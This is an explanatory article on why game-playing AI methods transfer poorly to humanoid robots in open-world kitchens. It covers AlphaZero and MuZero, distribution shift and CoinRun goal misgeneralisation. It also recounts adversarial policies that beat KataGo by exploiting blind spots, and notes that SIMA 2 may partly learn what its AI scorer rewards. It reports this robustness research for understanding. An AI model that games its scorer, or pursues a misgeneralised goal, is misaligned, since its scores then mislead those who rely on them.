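# General-purpose AI in humanoid robots: from the fixed rules of games to the open world

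## What a game gives a learner that the open world does not

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, so that it can work in rooms and with tools made for people. Most earlier robots ran programs written for one job. Developers now fit humanoids with general-purpose AI, such as large language and vision models, which are trained on broad data and can attempt many kinds of task. They hope to build a robot that a household can unpack, put in the kitchen and ask for help.

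A kitchen is part of the open world, a setting whose objects, events and goals nobody can list in advance. Some of AI's best-known successes came in games, where the rules, moves and scoring never change. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Whether similar success is possible in a kitchen depends on how much of AlphaZero's success came from the games themselves.

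Suppose a robot has to clear a table after dinner. One of the glasses is cracked, and a child reaches for a knife while the robot works.

### A game written as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

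- S, the set of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In chess it covers the pieces on the board, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved.
- A, the set of actions. In chess these are the legal moves.
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: the chance that the next state is s′ if the learner takes action a in state s.
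- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. A chess program typically gets 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an immediate one. Games that always end can use γ = 1.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A policy, written π(a | s), is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where t counts the steps.

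Chess has two players, so it fits this form only if the opponent's replies count as part of P. In self-play, where a system improves by playing against copies of itself, that part of P changes as the learner gets better, while the rules stay the same.

One can write the cleared table in the same notation. The trouble starts when somebody has to fill in the five parts.

| | Chess | Clearing the table |
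|---|---|---|
| Rules | A short rulebook settles every next position | Physics and people settle what happens next, and nobody has a full model of either |
| Moves | A few dozen legal moves in a typical position | Continuous motion of many joints, at any speed and force |
| Score | Win, draw or loss | "Clear the table", with no agreed test of having done it well |
| Resets | The pieces go back at once, for free | Somebody sweeps up the glass and buys another |
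| Practice | Millions of games on computers | Minutes per attempt, wear on the robot, and a child in the room |

*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) identifies three things that the reinforcement learning formalism assumes but a real room lacks: direct access to the state, a reward signal, and resets. Laboratories had mostly supplied these by adding equipment. One group used motion capture to track the state, another put a sensor on a door to detect whether it had opened, and a third had a second robot pick up the balls that the first one dropped.

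Zhu and colleagues then measured the effect of removing such help, using a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a target pose. With exact state information, a hand-written reward and resets, the hand needed about 200,000 samples to reach the required accuracy in training. Without resets, it needed about 500,000. When it had to work from camera images without resets, it never reached that accuracy. Some runs that looked good in training still produced poor policies, because the hand had spent nearly all its time close to the goal and had little practice starting from anywhere else. A reset carries information about the task because it puts the learner in the situations it will have to start from.

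The group found a partial solution by adding a second controller that kept disturbing the object, a compressed representation of the images, and a reward learned from pictures of the finished task. With these additions, a real three-fingered hand learned several skills with no human intervention during training. A robot can therefore learn without the resets and scores that a game provides, at least with one hand and one object at a time, but a dinner table holds many more objects, some of them breakable.

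### Why more rules do not close the gap

Engineers who tried to write a rulebook for a kitchen would run into a problem that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, met while trying to express common sense in logic. No list of the conditions an action needs in order to succeed is ever complete. McCarthy described this as the qualification problem in a 1977 lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. It is a companion to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged, which he and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969.

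McCarthy's example is the rule that if people get into a boat on one shore and it travels to the other, they end up on the other shore. The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. One can add those exceptions, but a critic will find more, such as his case of a passing hawk that drops dung into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. The rule should say that the boat will work "unless something prevents it", but nobody can list beforehand everything that might.

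In chess, a player may castle only if the king and the rook have not moved, no piece stands between them, and the king is not in check and does not cross or land on an attacked square. The list is complete because the rulebook defines castling, so nothing outside the rules can add a condition. A similar rule for a robot at a table might be that if the gripper closes on a glass and the arm rises, the glass leaves the table. This can fail if the glass is wet, cracked, stuck to the mat with dried juice, or held by a child, and no rulebook lists all the other ways it can fail.

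McCarthy proposed a style of reasoning that he named circumscription, in which one assumes that the obstacles one knows about are the only ones. He thought that people do this constantly and that robots would have to do it too. The conclusion is only a conjecture, and a new fact can overturn it. Circumscription could let a robot act on an incomplete list of obstacles, but it would not protect the robot from an important obstacle missing from that list.

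Today's learned policies probably still have this problem, even though they do not consult written preconditions. They rely on recorded examples instead of a list, and those examples are also finite. A policy trained on thousands of intact glasses behaves much like a written rule that does not mention cracks.

### Physics has fixed rules too

The open world has fixed rules too, since the laws of mechanics are the same in every kitchen. It differs from a game because the robot cannot observe the full state, lacks a correct model of contact, and has no stated goal.

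*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the first of these. An observation function, f, turns the state of the world into camera images, and the policy works from those images and an instruction. Let s₁ be a table with an intact glass on it, and s₂ the same table with a hairline crack on the far side of the glass. If f(s₁) = f(s₂), the policy gets the same input and has to choose its actions in the same way, although the right grip differs. The robot could check for a crack by turning the glass round or tapping it, but only if something prompts it to. The paper lists mass, friction and fragility among the hidden properties that change what a robot should do. Poker also hides part of the state, but every player knows which cards are in the deck.

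Contact is difficult even in a textbook case. Two fingers that each press on a glass with force N can hold it up only if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, m the mass of the glass and g the acceleration of gravity. With illustrative values of μ, each finger has to press on a 300-gram glass with about 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, and about 7.4 newtons if dishwater lowers μ to 0.2. A cracked glass might break at a force between the two. A camera measures neither the friction nor the breaking force, and a small error in force can determine whether the glass holds, slips or shatters.

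A game also gives the learner a clearly defined goal. Gao and colleagues define the goal of each robot task with a success function, which takes the whole sequence of states and actions and returns 1 or 0. This function is easy to write for their standard example, putting a carrot on a plate, but harder for "clear the table". A function that checks for an empty table would return 1 even if the robot swept everything onto the floor or the child took the knife. Adding exceptions brings back the qualification problem, this time for goals. McCarthy's lecture adds that a robot may have to take account of what other people want, and may first have to find out what that is. Chess opponents also have their own aims, but they can pursue them only through legal moves.

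### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Roboticists still cite this observation as Moravec's paradox. Posa (2025) wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots could not match a toddler's dexterity, especially in handling objects. Speakers at a conference that Fortune (2025) covered in December said that many humanoids that could do backflips still struggled with stairs or with picking up a glass of water.

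Moravec's paradox describes the past few decades fairly well, but it is much weaker as a law. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected in January 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically, that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will turn out easy. The objection has some merit, because tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, attract little research and so rarely enter the comparison. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, made the more cautious claim that how hard a task is for people correlates weakly, at best, with how hard it is for AI. If so, knowing that a four-year-old can carry a glass to the sink tells an engineer little about whether the task will be easy or hard for a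 robot.

A recent episode partly supports the sceptics. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of chores that he meant to be beyond what robots could then do, among them opening a lock with a key, spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence, which builds AI models for robots, reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that it had demonstrated first solutions to many of them by training its existing model further, with under nine hours of data for most tasks. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch could do.

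The average success rate was 52%, though, which is too low for everyday use. The company reported this figure itself, for arms with grippers rather than humanoids, and the robots had practice data for each chore.

Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. The web has a great deal of mathematics but almost nothing on how to move your arm while scrubbing a pan, because everybody knows how and nobody can put it into words. This explanation at least leads to a prediction, that physical skills should become easier for machines as recordings of them accumulate. It also implies that whatever the recordings leave out will remain difficult.

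### Distribution shift and four levels of novelty

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) states the problem formally. A model learns from pairs (x, y) drawn from a probability distribution P_train, and in use it meets pairs drawn from P_test. Distribution shift means that P_train ≠ P_test. For a robot that learns by copying people, x is what the cameras show and y is the right movement.

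Deployment can differ from training in several ways. In covariate shift, the inputs P(x) change while the right response to each input, P(y | x), stays the same, as when a robot trained in daylight works by lamplight. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) does not, as when glasses are far more common in a household than in the training data. In concept shift, the relation between input and right response itself changes, sometimes because of a feature that nobody observed, as with the cracked glass. Training on more varied pictures will help the robot cope with lamplight, but not with a crack on the side of the glass that no camera can see.

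Robots perform worse in scenarios unlike those in training, as the survey *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022) describes. The distribution of situations also changes while a system is in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to take a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its route has closed. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can fail even without a shift, on inputs so rare that the training sample barely contained them. For example, a child might grab for a knife at only one dinner in ten thousand.

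The formula P_train ≠ P_test does not distinguish between a new brand of mug and a kitchen fire. For judging robots it helps to separate four levels of novelty:

- New objects: the kitchen and the chore are familiar, but the robot has never trained on this glass or this knife. The cracked glass belongs here, with the complication that it may look like an old object.
- New places: the robot clears familiar plates in a stranger's house, where the table is lower and the sink is on the other side. Sinha and colleagues describe how a policy that has learned to recognise pans partly by the kitchen behind them could fail on a pan that is lying on a sofa.
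- New tasks: a robot that trained on clearing tables has to lay one, or to sort the leftovers. It may know every object in the room and still lack the behaviour.
- Unforeseen situations: an event occurs of a kind that neither the training data nor the designers anticipated. Suppose the makers recorded only adults sitting still. When the child's hand comes in, no way of clearing the table is the right response. The robot should stop, and then keep the knife out of reach or call an adult.

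The levels often occur together, since a stranger's kitchen is usually full of unfamiliar objects. One can also lead to another. If the cracked glass splits in the gripper and drops shards into the salad, a new object has created an unforeseen situation, at least for a robot whose makers never considered breakage. Researchers use "zero-shot" for tests without prior training on the thing tested, but readers learn little from the term unless they know whether the objects, the place or the task was new.

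Unforeseen situations are also the hardest to test, because a tester can vary only what somebody has thought of. Gao and colleagues sort the changes a robot may face into 22 types, which is about as thorough as such lists get, and they deliberately concentrate on short tasks with one change at a time. Once a design team has thought of children and knives, it can record examples and write tests for that situation, but there will be others it has not thought of.

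### Two meanings of "general-purpose AI in a humanoid body"

The phrase can refer to a language and vision model that directs a robot. The model uses the camera image and the request to select the next action, either in words or from a menu of skills, while separate controllers handle locomotion (moving the body through space) and manipulation. The phrase can also refer to a robot foundation model, a large model pretrained on varied data that outputs the robot's movements directly.

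In the Robot Olympics work, Physical Intelligence also trained a standard vision-language model on the same chores, without the company's large-scale robot pretraining. It completed none of them and got through 9% of the steps on average, against 72% for the model with robot pretraining. Knowledge from text and pictures is evidently a poor starting point for a model that has to produce movements, but the comparison does not show how well the same kind of model would give directions.

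At the dinner table, the two kinds of model would tend to fail differently. A directing model has a good chance of recognising the danger, because people have written a lot about children and knives, but it can only use skills the robot already has, and it has to respond before the child reaches the knife. A robot foundation model may have the finger control to lift the knife away but no training example of doing so because of a child. Developers can combine the two, so that the directing model chooses the action and the foundation model carries it out. This keeps the knife out of the child's hand only if the directing model flags the danger and the foundation model gets the gripper there in time.

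## How game-playing systems learn, and how they fail when conditions change

AlphaZero began its chess training in 2017 with random moves and the rules of the game. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the finished version lost none of its 100 match games against it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program repeatedly plays against itself, using a neural network to evaluate positions and a search to refine those evaluations, then uses the result of each game to correct the network. Every step depends on something that a game provides but that a robot working at a dinner table lacks.

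### One training cycle of AlphaZero

The network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, written together as θ. It takes a board position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is an estimate of the final result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Before training, both are close to meaningless. In chess the list has 4,672 entries, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero. This step requires a complete description of the state and a fixed list of actions, and the robot at the table has neither.

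Before each move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position, a procedure known as Monte Carlo tree search. The positions it examines form a tree, with moves as branches. For every move a from a position s, the program stores the number of visits N(s, a), the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it reached that way, and the network's probability P(s, a). Each simulation walks down the tree and at every position takes the move with the highest value of the PUCT formula:

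Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is higher for moves that have gone well so far. The other term is higher for moves that the network rates as promising but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The factor c is nearly constant. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), it rises from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

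Suppose the search has made 16 visits to three moves, with values rescaled so that a loss counts 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

For move B the sum is 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.90, so the next simulation follows B, although the network ranked A higher. If this line ends in checkmate against the program, it scores 0, and B's average drops to (4 × 0.60 + 0)/5 = 0.48. The sums are then about 0.76 for A and 0.74 for B, so the search returns to A. When a line stops before the end of the game, the search uses the network's value for the last position in place of the result.

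After 800 simulations, the three moves might have 560, 200 and 40 visits. Dividing these counts by 800 gives the search probabilities π = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and in training the program draws its move from these. It also mixes random noise into P at the top of the tree, so it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly.

All this depends on an exact simulator. The rules determine which position follows each move, whether the game is over and who has won, and the program can return to its starting point 800 times without consequence. A robot that searched the same way would need to know whether the cracked glass would hold under each possible grip.

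AlphaZero then plays the game to its end, choosing the moves for both sides. The final position gives the result z, and every position along the way becomes a training example with two targets, π and z. This is the step that needs resets and an opponent that is always available and equally strong. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million such games in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

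To learn from the examples, the program adjusts θ so as to reduce a loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. The third, scaled by a small constant λ, keeps the weights from growing too large. If the network had predicted v = 0.2 in the example and the program went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second would be −(0.70 ln 0.6 + 0.25 ln 0.3 + 0.05 ln 0.1), or about 0.77. The program adjusts the weights slightly 700,000 times to reduce the sum of these terms, using 4,096 positions each time. The search usually plays better than the network alone, so the network can improve by imitating it, and a better network then improves the next search.

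The loss only makes sense if z, the game's result, is unambiguous. If two referees disagreed about who had won, their verdicts would pull v, the predicted result, in opposite directions. Clearing a table, unlike a game, has no agreed result.

### What MuZero removes and what it keeps

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to produce the next position, list the legal moves, and detect the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues, also at DeepMind, built a successor, MuZero, that uses a learned model for all three. One function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third produces p and v from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network did from a board.

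To train the model, the program takes five consecutive moves from a game it has played, feeds them through the model, and compares the predictions with the moves the search recommended, the rewards received and the eventual outcome. The hidden state only has to support good predictions, so it need not resemble a chessboard. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games from screen images, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers.

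MuZero matters for robots because it shows that a planner can work without written rules. But it still relies on the real game to enforce the rules on every move it actually plays and to supply the list of legal moves in the current position. It also still needs a reward, which is one of the three things its model learns to predict. In Atari, the reward comes from the score on the screen.

MuZero also needs practice on the same scale. It used 20 billion frames per Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to use less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was roughly a third as high.

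The learned model has its own limits. In Go, MuZero kept benefiting from searches a hundred times longer than those in its training. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that this was presumably because the model was less accurate there. The model also predicts only one outcome for each action. A wet glass may stay in a robot's gripper or slip out, and a robot planning in a kitchen would have to allow for both.

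### The price in practice

The systems that practiced most in that period played games more like the physical world, with hidden information and continuous action. OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), played a team battle game. OpenAI said that by the time OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II. In January 2019, DeepMind said each agent in an early version had practiced for the equivalent of up to 200 years.

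AlphaStar's agents first learned from records of human games, then trained in a league of continually changing opponents (DeepMind, 2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the trained system was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. If clearing a table takes five minutes, one household robot would need more than 400 years of nonstop work to make as many attempts. Developers can spread the work over many robots, move it into a simulator, or start from human examples as AlphaStar did. Each of these options changes what the robot learns from, so it is important to know how learned policies behave when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

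### New levels of a familiar game

A chess game always starts from the same position. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games, a program generates each level from a random seed, so levels differ in layout, appearance and starting positions. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper on Procgen, describes an experiment in which agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next level whenever they finished one. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most of the games, but shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about each game in general.

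More varied training narrows the gap but does not easily close it. Standard algorithms still scored significantly worse on test levels than on training levels in all 16 games, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023). The number of levels needed depends on how much they vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) gives about 1,000 for a family of simple grid puzzles and more than 10,000 for Procgen. Researchers still use this test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains its agents on 200 levels of each game and tests them on an unlimited supply of others.

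Of the four levels of novelty, these count as new places, because the layout and look change while the rules, controls and goal stay the same. Nobody can convert 10,000 Procgen levels into a number of kitchens, but the result suggests that recording in a few dozen homes may not be enough for a company unless its robots start with knowledge that the Procgen agents lacked. Those agents learned only from the game.

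### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, shows that training on many levels does not help if they all share a feature that later changes. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward only when it reaches a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but it often missed the coin.

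Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but "fetch the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same points in training, so the score did not favour the intended goal. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 training levels, all with the coin at the right, and more levels of that kind would only have reinforced the wrong goal.

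The link between the coin and the end of the level changed. The coin and the task were familiar, so this too counts as a new place, though only a slightly different one. A robot could fail in the same way. If the dirty plates were beside the sink in every training kitchen, it might learn to wash whatever is beside the sink, including a clean vase.

This problem is easy to fix once somebody has found it. The 2021 study placed the coin at random in a share of the training levels, and the failure became less likely as that share grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, spread the coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had set up the failure themselves. In the 2023 study, the agent instead keeps learning in the changed levels without being told the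 score. This method requires less from the designers, but the agent needs time in the new setting, which a robot may not have if a child is reaching for a knife.

### When the game gets easier

Some new levels may simply be harder, so people would do worse on them too. To address this, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier by changing values in the game's memory while it ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields sideways by one to three pixels, which many people would not notice.

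The group tested a range of published and newly trained agents on 17 games and about 30 variations, without training the agents further. Every type of agent performed worse over the full set. Among the agents that work directly from pixels, IMPALA was the most robust, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that the group also gave to people, and the others lost more.

About 130 volunteers played those 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Scores rose on the changed version in 13 of the games. They fell slightly on a version of Bank Heist with extra police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze.

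Agents trained to play Pong, a simple form of table tennis on a screen, can fail when their opponent's behavior changes. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so agents learn to use the paddle's height to estimate the ball's height. When Blüml and colleagues froze that paddle after each of its shots, the game became easier, but the agents could no longer use the paddle to track the ball. Standard tools for explaining a network's output had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

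The comparison with people is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. The volunteers always played the changed version last, after the most practice, and they could adjust during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A percentage drop also doesn't show how high an agent's score was before the change. IMPALA still scored above the human expert on average over the changed games. But the volunteers' practice does not explain why an agent would do worse at crossing a road with no moving traffic.

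The changes belong to different levels of novelty. A recoloured object is a mild case of a new object, and the new maze is a new place. The stopped cars and the frozen paddle are harder to classify because the objects look the same but behave differently, as a cracked glass does. None of these changes gives the agent a new task.

Blüml and colleagues also tried agents that work from a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. These agents mostly ignored changes of colour, and one design lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But all of them did much worse after most changes to gameplay. A better description of the scene helps an agent handle changes in appearance, but the agent must also have learned the right reason for each action.

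### Beating a superhuman Go program

Unlike these tests, which all changed the game, the attacks on KataGo changed only the opponent. KataGo is a free Go program, trained in the style of AlphaZero, that is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat it. The opponents played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from their own moves, and used KataGo's network during their search to predict its replies.

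Wang and colleagues first succeeded with an opponent that tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while it was behind on the official count. The opponent won 99.9% of games, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, which worked perfectly against that opponent. But when they repeated the training, they got an opponent that used a different trick.

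In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The new opponent led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It lost 97% of games when running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond human strength. At ten million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

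The opponent itself loses to amateur Go players. After studying the opponent's games, an experienced player on the team beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others:

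- KataGo's extra training stopped the original attack. Newly trained attackers still beat the network of December 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations, and the stronger one of May 2024 in 56% at 65,536. Another attacker found a new trick without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a version that rarely lost to any attacker it had trained against. A fresh attacker with less than 5% of its training budget won 81% of games at 512 simulations, although only 4% at 4,096. The final attacker from the rounds themselves did better against deep search and won 42% at 65,536.
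- A different kind of network, a vision transformer, replaced the one that KataGo uses, in case the older design was to blame. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 simulations.

The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The strongest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later networks would resist attacks.

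The ring was an unforeseen situation for KataGo as first released. Every position was legal, but the training games had not prepared the program for a ring, and the developer had not anticipated one. The later variants are closer to new objects, because by then the developer knew about rings and the program had practised with them. The variants look much alike to a person and are equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one ring did not reliably carry over to the next.

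The attackers' win rates should not be read as failure rates in ordinary use, because the attackers were looking for weak points and people in a kitchen are not. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anybody exploiting the ring, so the weakness must have come up rarely in ordinary play. The attacks do show that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a gap that its average performance doesn't reveal, and that running a longer search does not necessarily find it. Results from Go can't be used to estimate how often a household would run into such a gap by accident.

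Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but a newer study of a card game gives a little evidence that the problem is wider. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), agents that were closely matched in direct play finished 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them. The study included only one such run per defence, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is another sign that strong play does not guarantee robustness. Before the attacks on Go, adversarial policies had also beaten simulated humanoids that had learned to compete by self-play.

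### Strategy and method

These failures concern strategy, meaning the moves a system has learned to make, and strategies transfer poorly. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network AlphaZero trained for chess cannot play Go well. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

The same training method can work for several games, even though a network trained on one game fails at another. Self-play, tree search and reinforcement learning carried over from Go to chess and shogi with almost the same settings, and MuZero applied most of this approach to Atari. DeepMind wrote in 2019 that it expected AlphaStar's methods to apply in many other domains. That claim was about methods, so a chess network's failure at Go is not evidence against it.

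Some parts of the method suit a kitchen better than others. Reinforcement learning can train a robot wherever somebody supplies a reward and enough attempts. Search could help a robot compare grips before it touches the glass, if its learned model of contact were good enough. Self-play suits a kitchen least, because clearing a table is not a contest, and a robot that had practised only with copies of itself would have learned little about children like the one at the table. Self-play makes more sense for robots that play physical sports.

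Self-play's weaknesses can also carry over to new systems. After the same attack also beat the vision transformer, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play training a likely cause of KataGo's blind spot. A program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and habits may never reach the positions where those habits fail. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did in its own way, but they did not test whether that would remove the weakness.

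The CoinRun results are more hopeful. Reinforcement learning first produced an agent that ran past the coin, but after researchers moved some coins in training, the same method produced one that fetched it. Training a single agent on many different games applies the same idea to whole tasks. Varying the training works best when designers know what to vary. Even then it can fall short, since KataGo still lost to new versions of a shape even though its developer had known exactly which shape to add to the training.

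## Training on many games, and whether it carries over to robots

Researchers could fix the CoinRun agent by moving the coin around because they already knew that the coin's position mattered. A more ambitious proposal is to train one agent on so many different games that nobody has to guess what will change. Supporters argue that an agent that has coped with thousands of sets of rules must have learned general skills, namely how to explore, notice what its actions do, and pursue a goal it has just been given. It could then handle a new game as one more variation. The boldest version of the argument extends this to a robot working in a kitchen.

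But the CoinRun problem could return on a larger scale if all the training games share a feature that kitchens lack, such as a button that picks things up.

### XLand

DeepMind tried the idea in 2021 with XLand, a program that generates simple 3D worlds full of ramps and coloured shapes, and games to play in them. A goal might be to hold a purple pyramid or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The agents played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind tested them on games it had kept out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and the agents could take part in nearly all of them. When an agent had no obvious plan, it often moved objects around until it happened to meet the goal.

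In 2023 DeepMind followed this with the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which had to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects would turn into a third when they touched. AdA got several tries at each game and had a memory that lasted from one try to the next, so it could experiment in an early try and use the results later. It did this without changing its weights. According to DeepMind, it worked out new games about as quickly as people did.

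A robot would need a similar ability in an unfamiliar kitchen. But all XLand games came from one generator, with the same physics and controls, so a new game was only a new combination of familiar parts. AdA's experiments could also fail without doing any damage.

### SIMA 2 and commercial games

Commercial video games vary much more, because different studios made them for human players. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a single agent on seven such games and three research environments.

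The agent receives a stream of images from the screen and an instruction, roughly what a human player gets. Its core is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language and vision model. The model writes text in a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The text can also contain remarks to the user and private reasoning. When a user told the agent to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red one and walked there.

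The team first trained the model to imitate recordings of people playing, paired with instructions. They also included a smaller set of recordings for which a larger Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Pro model only 7.0%. As in the Robot Olympics, knowledge from text and pictures was not enough. With the training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

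SIMA 2 had trained on those games. The team also tested it zero-shot on new ones, using ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village, and 50 types of task in Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in each game, apparently meaning percentage points. In Minecraft it completed 26 types of task at least some of the time, compared with two for SIMA 1. The places, menus and look of the objects were new, but many of the tasks, such as gathering wood or fighting monsters, resembled those in training. Gemini's training data also presumably included a great deal of text about Minecraft.

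The SIMA Team also recruited people who had played video games but never Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of the selected Minecraft tasks and 32% of the selected ASKA tasks. The team took this as a sign that the agent was approaching a newcomer's level, but warned against a close comparison because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent explored badly. After two or three tasks, the people had also learned how the game worked and no longer counted as newcomers, a difficulty with the measurement that matters more for robots.

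SIMA 2 can improve with practice too, but it needs a training process around it. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable in the current scene. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The two Gemini models thus provide the tasks and scores that an open world lacks.

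In ASKA, the agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience. The same Gemini model scored the agent during training and in these results, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model rewards. The agent's progress in the game is a better check. When a person gave the instructions, the improved version progressed much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

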